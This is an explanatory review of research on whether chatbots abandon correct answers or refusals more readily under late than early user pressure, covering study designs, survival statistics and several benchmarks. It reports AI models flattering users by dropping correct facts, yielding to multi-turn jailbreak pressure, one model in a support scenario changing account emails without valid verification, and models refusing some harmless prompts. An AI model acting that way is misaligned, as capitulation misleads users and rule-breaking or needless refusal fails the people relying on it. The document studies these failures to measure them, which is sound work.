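# Whether language models give way more readily to pressure late in a conversation than early

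## What does it mean for pressure to come early or late?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Their developers train them further to answer questions accurately and refuse harmful requests, but a chatbot may still drop a correct answer because the user objected to it, or carry out a request that it refused a few messages earlier. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) briefly reviews earlier findings that several kinds of model behaviour get worse over the course of a conversation. This decline alone does not show which aspect of a long conversation causes it.

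In an invented example, a user writing a pub quiz asks a chatbot which lake is the deepest in the world. The chatbot correctly answers Lake Baikal. In a second message, the user says they are quite sure it is Lake Tanganyika. The chatbot keeps its answer, and they move on to other questions. Over the next hour, the user pastes in several pages of old quizzes and disputes four more correct answers, and the chatbot backs down on one. In the fortieth message, the user repeats the objection about the lake word for word. This time the chatbot apologises and puts Tanganyika on the answer sheet.

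The objection, the fact and the model are the same at message 2 and message 40. A language model does not tire, and it carries nothing over from one reply to the next except text. Any difference between the two replies must therefore come from the text that the model read before each one, or from chance. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same text can produce a firm answer on one occasion and an apology on the next.

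### How a chat model reads a conversation

OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to a model as independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, the developer's program resends the earlier messages, including the model's replies, followed by the new message. Some services store the history so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still takes all of it as input every time. When the quiz-writer sends a fortieth message, the model receives a transcript of 79 messages (40 from the user and 39 of its own) and generates the next reply. The transcript need not come from a real conversation. A researcher can write one by hand, or change one line of a real one, and the model will still reply to it.

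The context is all the text the model reads before it replies, including the developer's instructions, earlier messages and any documents. The context window is the limit on its length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the new reply has to fit within it too. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a size of up to one million tokens, depending on the model. Ordinary conversations are usually much shorter. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 people each used a chatbot for two weeks in one unbroken conversation, averaging 90 queries and 34,416 tokens.

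When a conversation outgrows the context window, a chat application may drop the oldest messages or replace the early part with a summary. The context can also differ from what the user sees. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic keeps that reasoning in the context for its newer large models but strips it from earlier turns for its older ones. So two models can have different contexts at message 40 even if the visible conversation is the same.

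### Refusing, being accurate and giving way

A model gets most of its knowledge from learning to continue text, but it learns to refuse requests in post-training, when developers show it example replies and then reward the better of its own. For years OpenAI trained its models to judge the user's prompt and either comply in full or refuse. Since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, training has instead penalised replies that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewarded safe replies for being useful. In a long conversation, a user has many messages in which to build up an innocent-looking purpose for a request. A model that judges its own reply should, at least in principle, depend less on that stated purpose. OpenAI has also trained models to reason through its written safety policies before they answer. Even so, OpenAI's *Deliberative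 alignment* acknowledges that models with extensive safety training still comply with some malicious prompts and refuse some harmless ones.

Models have no separate mechanism for accuracy. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) asked for factual answers based on reliable evidence. Post-training can reward such answers, but it can also reward agreement, which people tend to like, and many researchers blame it for models' tendency to side with the user. Post-training may be only part of the cause, because Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found the tendency before post-training in most of the models whose development they traced.

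Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It includes more than the behaviour in the quiz example, since a chatbot that praises a weak essay is sycophantic even if it hasn't taken anything back. Pressure is any user message intended to make the model drop a position it has taken, whether a factual claim or a refusal. Capitulation is dropping a correct answer or a warranted refusal under pressure and without a good new reason, as the model did at message 40. A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to do something its safety training was meant to make it refuse. Some jailbreaks work at the first attempt, and these don't involve capitulation because the model never took a position to abandon.

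### When the model ought to change its answer

The words "with no good new reason" matter in that definition because a chatbot is sometimes right to change its answer. If the quiz-writer had explained at message 40 that the round was about Africa, the right answer would have been Tanganyika, and the chatbot should have switched from Baikal. Users also change their minds about what they want, and a chatbot should follow them when they do.

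Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, turn this into two rules, which they illustrate with a team lead who believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the user only insists that the chatbot take their side, it should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. If the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the chatbot should revise its view, and refusing to do so is also a failure. Pulipaka and colleagues fault some earlier tests for scoring every changed answer as sycophancy. That objection is fair when a test is supposed to measure harm, but weaker when the aim is only to learn how easily a model changes its answer. Huang and Cai, for instance, write the model's first answer themselves and run each item with both possible verdicts, so they deliberately count changes from wrong answers as well as from right ones.

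Refusals have the same complication. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. A user who is refused and then explains that they run a shop has given a real reason, so a model that then answers has not given in to pressure. The user may be lying. OpenAI accepted that risk for material of this kind and treated the lie as misuse by a person, but it did not let any stated purpose justify detailed instructions for making dangerous drugs. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, with a new subsection about context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the subsection explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should shape a model's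 understanding of what people intend.

A model that treated message 40 exactly as it treated message 2 would be ignoring any evidence that had come up since. A test of early against late pressure must therefore ensure that neither the late push nor the messages in between give the model a new reason to yield.

### Five things that grow together

In the quiz conversation at least five quantities went up between the two objections, and any of them could have produced the apology.

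Turn position is the number of turns before the pressure arrives, but studies count turns differently. In *EUDAIMONIA* a turn is a user message together with its reply, while the ten turns of a *FIGS* conversation are five user messages and five replies. Turn 10 in one study can therefore be twice as many messages into the conversation as turn 10 in another. The numbers 2 and 40 above count only the user's messages. It is not obvious how position could matter by itself, but one possibility is that long conversations may be unfamiliar to the model. In WildChat, a widely used collection of real chatbot conversations, conversations average only 2.5 turns, as Jain and colleagues point out, and a model trained mostly on exchanges of that length might behave less predictably at message 40.

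The amount of earlier pressure also grew, from none before the first objection to five objections (one about the lake and four about other answers) before the last. People usually mean this buildup when they talk about wearing a model down.

The context also grew from a few dozen tokens to many thousands, mostly because of the pasted quizzes. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect called context rot. A model might therefore stop following an instruction or fail to recall a fact even when nobody is pressuring it.

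The content of the earlier messages, and not only their number, can make the model more or less likely to give way. The model continues a transcript that includes its own earlier replies. By message 40, those included two firm statements about Baikal, which might make another more likely, and one retreat under protest, which might make another retreat more likely. Two conversations of equal length and with equal pressure can differ completely in how the model has behaved so far.

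Finally, by late in a conversation, the model has had more chances to fail. If it gives way to one push in twenty, regardless of when the push comes, a user who keeps pushing will probably succeed eventually, even though the model has not weakened. Distinguishing this from real weakening requires care with rates such as the hazard, which is the chance that the model first fails at a given turn after holding until then.

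### Four study designs

Researchers separate these quantities by holding some of them still while others move. Four designs do most of this work.

| Design | Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pressure | The first push against later ones in the same conversation | All five quantities | The fact or request in dispute |
| Harmless turns, then one push | One push after few or many ordinary messages | Turn position, tokens, content | Earlier pressure (none), chances to fail (one) |
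| Remove and replay | The same final push with and without certain earlier turns | Whatever the researcher cuts or rewrites | The final push, chances to fail (one) |
| Pad the context | The same push with little or much added text | Tokens, and the content of the padding | Turn position, earlier pressure, chances to fail |

Repeating the pressure comes closest to what a stubborn user does, and it can show whether models give way and at which push. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses three pushes, and *Jagged Judges* (2026) compares a single push with ten turns of sustained pressure. This design alone cannot show why a late push succeeded, because the conversation gets longer as the pushes accumulate. Adding a parallel conversation with as many turns but no pressure helps a good deal, and *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) runs neutral and pressing prompts over the same turns for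 this purpose. Pushes scripted in advance can stay identical throughout, while adaptive pushes, such as those from the simulated users in *FIGS*, respond to the model's latest reply. Adaptive pushes are more realistic, but a late one may succeed because it is a better push than the earlier ones. The researcher also has to decide whether one lapse counts as failure, because models sometimes withdraw a concession a turn or two later.

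The second design puts harmless turns before a single push. Here the quiz-writer would spend 38 messages on fonts, prizes and the order of the rounds, and only then dispute the lake. If models drop Baikal more often than they do at message 2, earlier pressure cannot be the cause, but the number of turns, the number of tokens or the subject matter could be. The design also needs a version with no push, because extra conversation can lower accuracy by itself. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), neutral clarifying turns cut accuracy by 4.43 percentage points although the task had not changed. Huang and Cai found that models abandon answers even when nobody objects, so they include a neutral remark in their tests. A finding that harmless turns have no effect would be weak evidence about how models respond to a user who objects forty times.

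Removing and replaying is the most precise way to test the effect of the history's content. The researcher takes the transcript that ended in the apology, deletes the model's earlier retreat or rewrites it as a firm answer, and sends the rest again with the same final objection. If the model now holds its position, the retreat mattered. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses a simpler, related design that delivers the same push either in the opening prompt or after the model has written its own answer. Deleting the retreat shortens the transcript, so a careful study fills the gap with neutral text of equal length. The replay also leaves the later messages unchanged, so if the retreat encouraged the user to press harder, the replay keeps that extra pressure and misses part of the retreat's effect.

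An edited history may also be one the model would never have produced. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) raises this problem for spoken-dialogue models, and it is worse for text models that write out their reasoning. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning cryptographically and returns an error if anyone alters it, so a researcher can rewrite such a model's earlier replies but not the reasoning that preceded them.

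A researcher can best isolate length by padding the context with a long document while keeping the number of messages the same. The objection still comes second, but it now follows, say, a hundred thousand tokens of old quizzes. If the model then capitulates more often, the cause is probably either the added length or the content of the padding, and testing several kinds of padding helps to tell which. As with harmless turns, the test also needs a version without the push, because a model that misplaces the deepest lake when nobody has objected has lost accuracy rather than capitulated. Padding is also a poor imitation of a conversation, because the model wrote none of it. To test the effect of turn position more directly, a researcher can compare the same text delivered as a single block and as forty separate messages, each followed by a bare acknowledgement.

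## Has the model weakened, or has it only had more chances to fail?

Suppose a researcher repeats the quiz-writer's objection up to 25 times, and does the same with hundreds of other questions the chatbot first answered correctly. The share of answers lost will go up as the pushes accumulate, whether or not the model weakens. To tell whether the model has weakened, the researcher must choose carefully which failures to count at each turn and how many conversations to divide them by.

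Take a turn to be one push and the model's reply to it, and let T be the turn at which the model first gives way. In these terms the hazard, the chance of a first failure at turn t after holding until then, is:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

Survival, S(t), is the chance that the model is still holding after t turns. It has to get through every one of them, so survival is a product:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

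The cumulative failure rate is 1 − S(t), the share of conversations with at least one failure by turn t.

If a model that has held so far has a 5% chance of giving way at each turn (a constant hazard of 5%), it will have failed in 23% of conversations after five turns, 40% after ten and 72% after 25, since 0.95^25 is about 0.28. Yet the 25th push is no more likely than the first to move a model that is still holding. The cumulative failure rate can never fall, because a conversation that contains a failure will always contain it. Under a constant hazard, each turn adds fewer failures than the one before because fewer conversations remain, so a cumulative curve that gets steeper means that the hazard is rising.

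Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, report a cumulative rate over 25 turns, counting questions that the model got wrong at the outset as failures at turn 1. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how readily AI agents assist with illicit tasks, uses the same mathematics but counts attack strategies tried instead of turns. Someone who wants to know how long an agent will withstand a determined attacker needs a cumulative rate, and whether the agent weakened or the attacker just kept trying doesn't matter to them.

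### Conversations that stop before a failure

Some conversations end without the model giving way, because the test reaches its last turn, the money runs out or the simulated user stops applying pressure. Statisticians call such conversations censored, meaning that the researcher knows only that any failure would have come after the conversation ended.

Suppose 100 conversations receive a first push and the model gives way in 10. Funding then runs out for 30 of the other 90. The remaining 60 receive a second push, and the model gives way in 6. Counting the 30 stopped conversations as successes gives a failure rate of 16%, which is too low because they never faced the second push. Leaving them out gives 16 failures in 70, or 23%, which is too high because it ignores 30 conversations in which the model withstood the first push. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical research,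 takes the conversations that faced each push, finds the share in which the model held out, and multiplies those shares. Here that gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a failure rate of 19%. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies the method to dialogues of up to ten turns, counting the first unsafe reply as the failure.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that the conversations that stopped would have failed at the same rate as the others. This is reasonable when every run stops at a fixed last turn, but less so when something in the conversation ends it. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a language model plays the attacker, and a run ends when the attack succeeds, when the attacker refuses to write a prompt two rounds in a row, or after ten rounds. If the attacker refuses mainly when the objective is most harmful, and those are also the objectives the target is most likely to resist, then the easier cases stay in the test and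 the estimate will overstate failure. A single refusal doesn't end the run, but it uses up a round in which the target receives nothing, so round 6 may be only the fifth push.

### Replies after the first failure

Many tests continue after the model has given way, so researchers can report a per-turn failure rate, the share of all replies at turn t that are failures. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) track such a rate and state that it includes replies after the first unsafe one.

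This rate can also rise without the model weakening. Suppose a model that is holding has a 5% chance of giving way on any turn, and a model that has just given way has a 90% chance of doing so again on the next turn.

| Push | Hazard | Cumulative failure rate | Per-turn failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 27% |
| 25 | 5% | 72% | 33% |

The per-turn failure rate levels off at about a third, where the model recovers as many answers each turn as it newly loses. If it never recovered any, the per-turn rate would equal the cumulative rate. In this case, the per-turn rate rises from 5% to 33% entirely because models stay in a failure they have already made, although a chart of the rise looks like a model wearing down. The conversation may itself cause models to stay in a failure, since the model reads its own earlier concession before it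 replies. That would be an effect of what the earlier turns contain, and it wouldn't show that late pressure works better on a model that has conceded nothing.

Averaging over turns loses even more information. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called MT-Consistency, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and then faces eight rounds of challenges, whether or not it gives way. They point out that a model that errs only in round 1 has the same average accuracy as one that errs only in round 2. Their own score gives each round more weight than all later rounds combined. This suits someone who worries most about early mistakes, but it is nearly useless for comparing early pushes with late ones.

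The paper also reports the average round at which a model's answer first changes, but it contradicts itself on how to score runs in which the answer never changes. The formula gives such a run a value one above the last round, while the sentence below it gives −1. Using −1 would lower the average for a model that holds firm, making it look as if it gave way early. The published average of 6.84 for GPT-4o, in a test of eight rounds, fits the formula much better.

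### Why a falling hazard does not prove that a model hardens

The hazard avoids both problems because it leaves out conversations in which the model has already failed. But researchers nearly always compute it by pooling many different questions, which can bias it in the opposite direction.

Suppose a test has 800 questions. The model is shaky on half of them, giving way to each push with a constant probability of 0.5, and firm on the other half, giving way with a constant probability of 0.05.

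| Push | Shaky questions left | Firm questions left | Expected first failures | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 220 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 200 | 380 | 119 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 361 | 68 | 14.8% |

By the tenth push, the pooled hazard has fallen to close to 5%. It falls because the model has already given way on the questions where it was easiest to move, and those questions have dropped out. The fall doesn't show that a model becomes harder to move after standing its ground a few times.

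Medical statisticians know this problem well and call the hidden differences between individuals frailty. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, imagine an unknown gene that gives half a population a constant death rate of 0.5, while the other half has a rate of 0.1. The overall rate starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1, although nobody's risk has changed. They then add a drug that halves the rate in both groups. The drug seems to lose some of its effect for a while, because it keeps more of the vulnerable people alive. At time 5, 27% of the survivors on the drug carry the gene, against 12% of those without the drug. A safeguard that halved a chatbot's hazard on every question could seem to wear off in the same way. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* explains that when each individual can fail only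 once, a difference that shrinks because the frail have already failed can look the same as an effect that has faded.

Dropout can also hide real weakening. If every probability in the example above grew by a tenth with each push (0.5, 0.55, 0.605 for the shaky questions and 0.05, 0.055, 0.0605 for the firm ones), the pooled hazard would still fall, from 27.5% to 22.6% and then 17.0%.

A rising pooled hazard is better evidence of change. If each question's hazard is constant, dropout alone can only lower the pooled figure. But the hazard can rise without any change in the model if each kind of challenge is used only once per conversation, which is a common design. In one of the *Firm or Fickle?* experiments, each conversation contains eight kinds of challenge, each used once, in random order. A model that always gave way to one of the eight and never to the others would have a hazard of one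 in eight at the first push, one in seven at the second, and certainty at the eighth if it got that far. The hazard rises because the model has held out only in conversations where the effective challenge has yet to come. Choosing each challenge at random from all eight, with repeats allowed, would keep the hazard at one in eight.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, found that hazards differ between models. They ran 84,540 trials of a game based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. No user presses the model. At each of 20 steps, the model either waits or takes the smaller reward, which ends the run. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small it had two peaks, one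 of them late.

Mixing patient and impatient characters would produce an early peak, and these runs certainly mixed them. The researchers told some models to act as a child, which made the odds of taking the reward at any given step 8.65 times those for an adult. Runs with impatient characters would tend to end first. Mixing runs that each have a constant chance of ending can't produce a second peak late in the game, so the two models that had one probably behaved differently as the end approached. But the game gave the models the current step number every time, so they may have been reacting to that number rather than to anything that had built up over the run.

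Unlike researchers who study patients, those who study chatbots can put the same question to the same model as often as they like, starting from scratch each time. With enough repeats, they can estimate a separate hazard for each question. Alternatively, they can randomly assign each question to receive a single push, either early or after many harmless turns, so that no conversation drops out because of an earlier push.

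### Sudden and gradual shifts in *Time-to-Inconsistency*

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to MT-Consistency, using a version with 700 questions in 39 subjects at four levels of difficulty. They tested nine models, all since superseded: OpenAI's GPT-4o and open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large. They kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct and followed each for up to eight challenges, 36,951 turns in all. The challenges ranged from a mild request to confirm the answer to rudeness, claimed expertise and pretended agreement with a wrong answer. They counted the first incorrect answer as the failure and treated conversations with no failure in eight turns as censored.

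They were mainly interested in drift, their term for how far the conversation had shifted in meaning. A program turned each message into a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages with similar meanings, and they measured the distance between lists. Sudden drift is the distance between one user message and the next, and cumulative drift is the running total of those distances. Another measure compares the new message with the whole conversation so far. The analysis also included message length, subject, difficulty and which model was answering.

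Li and colleagues fitted three types of statistical model. Cox models assume that each factor multiplies the hazard. Accelerated failure time models assume that each factor stretches or shrinks the time until failure. Random survival forests combine many decision trees and assume neither. Sudden drift was the most dangerous factor in the first two. For GPT-4o, one extra unit of sudden drift multiplied the hazard by about 4.7 in the Cox model and cut the expected time to failure to about 15% in the accelerated failure time model. Cumulative drift appeared to be protective, stretching the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 depending on the model. They conclude that abrupt jumps destabilise a model but that it can adapt to gradual changes in a conversation.

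The numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. The challenges are fixed templates, so a large jump between two messages mostly means that the test has switched to a very different kind of challenge, and the analysis doesn't include the kind of challenge as a factor. The apparent effect of sudden drift may simply come from the more persuasive templates.

The evidence for the protective effect is even weaker, because cumulative drift grows with every turn the model survives. The accelerated failure time models use a single summary of drift for each conversation. If that summary stops at the first failure, longer survival produces higher cumulative drift, and drift would look protective even if it had no effect. The Cox models avoid this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, but they have a different one. Where each challenge appears only once, a conversation that has already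 had its biggest jumps has milder ones left. The protective effect is also inconsistent with another part of the paper, which describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds against more than 7.8 for low-risk ones.

The study offers less evidence than its title suggests on whether late pushes work better than early ones. The effect of sudden drift changed over the conversation, but a hazard ratio averaged over all eight turns doesn't show whether the same drift did more damage late. Li and colleagues also describe the risk of failure as accelerating, but they base this on how much better the accelerated failure time models predict the later turns, not on the raw hazard at each turn. Even a rising raw hazard would be ambiguous if each type of challenge came up only once per conversation.

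The predictions look good. On conversations held back for testing, the best models correctly picked which of two would fail first about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The accelerated failure time models also had roughly half the prediction error of the Cox models. Some of that gap is suspicious, because one version's error falls to 0.000 at the eighth turn, which is too good for an outcome that is still uncertain. This may be because the scoring treated every conversation as over by then, including those in which the model never failed.

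Li and colleagues also used one of the models to build an alarm that goes off when the estimated chance of failure within the next two turns gets too high. In a test on 140 recorded conversations, it gave a warning before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that did not. A simpler alarm based on drift alone gave a warning before 62% of the failures and had a false alarm rate of 32%. Most conversations in this test failed, however. If only 1% of ordinary conversations were heading for a failure and the same rates applied, about one warning in 25 would be correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never connected the alarm to a live system, and that they have tested their findings on only one family of challenges, over eight turns, with one way of measuring meaning.

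### What a study has to report

The most useful data a study can publish are two counts for each turn: the number of conversations in which the model had not yet given way when the push came, and the number of those in which it then gave way. Readers can calculate the hazard, survival and cumulative rate from these counts. Questions that the model got wrong before any push need a separate count, because it had no correct answer to abandon.

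If a study gives only cumulative rates, a reader can calculate the average hazard between two turns. Suppose 30% of conversations have failed by turn 5 and 60% by turn 25. Survival drops from 1 to 0.7 over the first five turns, an average hazard of 6.9% per turn. It drops from 0.7 to 0.4 over the next twenty, an average of 2.8% per turn. Cumulative failures doubled while the hazard fell by more than half. As we saw with the two groups of questions, this drop doesn't prove that the model became more resistant to pressure.

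The counts also show how much evidence is left at the end. With 100 questions and a constant hazard of 5%, the model will not yet have given way on only about 29 when the 25th push arrives. It will probably give way on one or two of those, which is far too few to distinguish a hazard of 5% from one of 10%. Bartlett and colleagues suggest comparing groups with measures that are easier to interpret than hazard ratios, such as survival at a chosen time or average survival up to a fixed limit. These work well for comparing two chatbots under the same series of pushes, but they can't show where in the series the hazard changed, because both combine the effects of all the earlier pushes.

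A study must also report what ends a run, whether runs continue after a failure, and what counts as a turn. It must report whether the pushes are scripted or adaptive, whether their wording stays the same, and whether each type can be used more than once. Readers need results for individual questions, or repeated runs of each question, to check whether the pool of questions has changed over time.

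None of this shows that turn position causes a rising hazard, even when the hazard rises for each question taken separately, because earlier pressure accumulates along with the turns. The study also needs a comparison set in which the same push comes at the same turn after harmless messages of similar length, with questions randomly assigned to the two sets.

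## Do models drop correct facts more readily after repeated challenges?

*Jagged Judges* reports that in the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, asking models once whether they were sure of an answer cut their accuracy by 5–25%. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which tested 17 models, all since superseded, in five-turn conversations. The benchmark scored them by Turn of Flip, the average turn at which a model first departs from the position it should hold.

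Tests from 2026 use newer models and many more conversations, but their results appear to conflict. When researchers write the challenges in advance, most of the models that give way do so at the first challenge. But when another language model plays the user and argues back, failures continue to occur for 20 turns or more.

### Pushes written in advance

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* tested eight models, with reasoning switched off, on 200 items ranging from plain facts and logic puzzles to political opinions and small personal decisions. After the model's first reply, a scripted user pressed for a different answer three times, more directly each time. In 12 of the 13 versions of the script, the user also added a claim of expertise, a statement of their feelings or something similar. Two other models graded the replies, and where they agreed, their verdict matched that of three human readers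 on 118 of 120 sampled replies.

Excluding conversations in which the models endorsed the user's answer from the start, they had adopted it by the end in 2,453 of 18,631 conversations (13%). Of these concessions, 84.0% first appeared after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. Counting only concessions that lasted to the end, the chance that a model would concede if it had not already done so was roughly 11% at the first push, 1.4% at the second and 1.0% at the third.

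About 53% of those concessions, going by the paper's results for each type of item, concern choices with no correct answer, such as whether to unwind with a bath or a walk. Nearly all of these came at the first push. Without them, the share of concessions that began at the first push drops to about 68%. The first push was still the most likely to make a model concede, with a hazard of about 4.6%, compared with about 1% for each later push.

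The models rarely gave up plain facts such as the capital of France, adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations after three pushes. On logic puzzles, they gave in more often when the user's answer was harder to disprove, which the study measures by the smallest number of clues needed to rule it out. They ended up accepting the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16.

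When models gave way on hard puzzles, they usually had no correct answer to give up, so most of these concessions were not capitulation. The researchers judged whether a model could solve a puzzle by its first answers in the other 12 versions of the conversation. Models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they usually solved and 35.5% of those about hard puzzles they usually failed. Even when a model had correctly answered a puzzle it usually got wrong, it gave way in 27 of 70 conversations. With the maximum amount of reasoning, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, solved nearly all the hard puzzles, and neither ended any conversation about a puzzle or a set of equations by accepting a wrong answer.

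Some models also withdraw their concessions. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, accepted the wrong answer at some point in 59.8% of hard-puzzle conversations, but still accepted it after the last push in only 12.5%. Across all eight models, when a model withdrew a concession on a question with a known answer, it returned to the correct answer only 23% of the time. Otherwise, it gave a third answer or took no position. A test that checks only whether the model ends up agreeing with the user will therefore miss some cases where the model has dropped a correct answer.

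### Telling good judgement from stubbornness

A test like this rewards a model that nobody can correct, and Pulipaka and colleagues make the same criticism of SYCON Bench. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the same pressure to questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong.

Researchers asked seven models each question four times and kept only the questions on which all four answers agreed, up to 150 answered correctly and 150 answered incorrectly per model. A scripted user then pressed for a wrong answer to the first group and the right answer to the second, either pushing up to three times with growing force or repeating one sentence up to five times. Each conversation stopped when the model first conceded, so the results directly give the hazard, which is the chance that a model concedes at a given push if it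 hasn't already. The hazard was highest at the first push in 55 of the 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and question group, and the exception depends on a single conversation.

That is strong evidence that models still holding a correct answer do not become much more likely to give way over three to five scripted pushes. It is weaker evidence that models become more resistant, because the answers they give up most easily drop out first. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave way to a wrong user in 96–100% of conversations, so almost no correct answers were left to challenge in the later pushes. In a neutral control, where the user only asked the model to double-check, models changed between 0% and 21% of their correct answers, depending on the model. Every kind of pressure changed more correct answers than the control did in every model.

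To separate judgement from stubbornness, Basta and colleagues use two measures from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Let H be the share of conversations in which the model accepts the answer of a user who is right, and F the share in which it accepts the answer of a user who is wrong. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then:

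d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity, d′, is zero for a model that gives way equally often to users who are right and users who are wrong, and it grows as the model accepts more right answers relative to wrong ones. The bias, c, is negative for a model that gives way readily to everybody and positive for a reluctant one. When the user simply disagreed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna accepted 46% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.6 and a c of 0.9. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 79% and 55%, for a d′ of 0.7 and a c of −0.5. When users cited a textbook, DeepSeek-V3.2 no longer distinguished those who were right from those who were wrong. It accepted 93% of the right answers, which cited real books, and 97% of the wrong ones, which cited books the researchers had invented.

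The researchers also tested an instruction called evidence-gated revision. It tells the model to re-check its answer when a user invokes insistence, status or emotion, and to change the answer only if the check or a specific argument supports doing so. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut the rate at which Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate at which Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. For GPT-6 Luna, these rates fell from 7% to 1% and from 61% to 32%. Ministral 3 3B, a small model from Mistral, gave way about as often as before. Only Llama's sensitivity improved, and part of that gain arose because both its rates started so close to 100% that sensitivity was hard to measure.

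The result makes sense because the scripted users gave no argument. Users who were right sent nearly the same message as users who were wrong, and the model could tell them apart only by working through the question again. The user was right only on questions that the model had already got wrong four times in a row. An instruction to demand evidence might work better with users who can provide it.

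Giving way on answers did not predict giving way on actions. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never broke this rule in the 960 conversations each had without valid verification. Ministral 3 3B broke it in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed some kind of authority. Across 1,260 conversations, repeating the demand never worked on any model. The models had a written rule and a trustworthy report of whether the user met it, so they never had to weigh their own judgement against the user's.

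### A user who argues back

In SPINE, Tang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who sincerely believes something false. The simulated user reads the model's last reply, picks one of 24 tactics and answers in one sentence. It must make a new argument each time and may never concede. Turn 1 is the opening question, so a full 25-turn run contains 24 challenges.

In one scenario, 100 questions take a false premise for granted, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. In the other, 100 requests for advice assume that a stereotype is true. The researchers count a collapse only when the model asserts the false premise as a general truth in its own voice, and the run ends there. An apology doesn't count, and neither does going quiet about the correct fact. These are the cumulative collapse rates for the four commercial models:

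| Model | Wrong at turn 1 | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 20 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False premises** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| **Stereotypes** | | | | | | |
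| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 9% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 30% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 41% | 54% | 57% | 60% | 62% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that tests of only a few turns underestimate sycophancy. Such tests do underestimate how often a persistent user eventually succeeds, but to see whether models weaken over time we need the hazard for each block of turns. This is the share of runs in which the model gave up its correct answer during the block, out of those in which it still held that answer at the start. The next table gives these hazards, excluding questions that the model got wrong at turn 1. We calculated them from the published rates; Tang and colleagues do not report them.

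| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False premises** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
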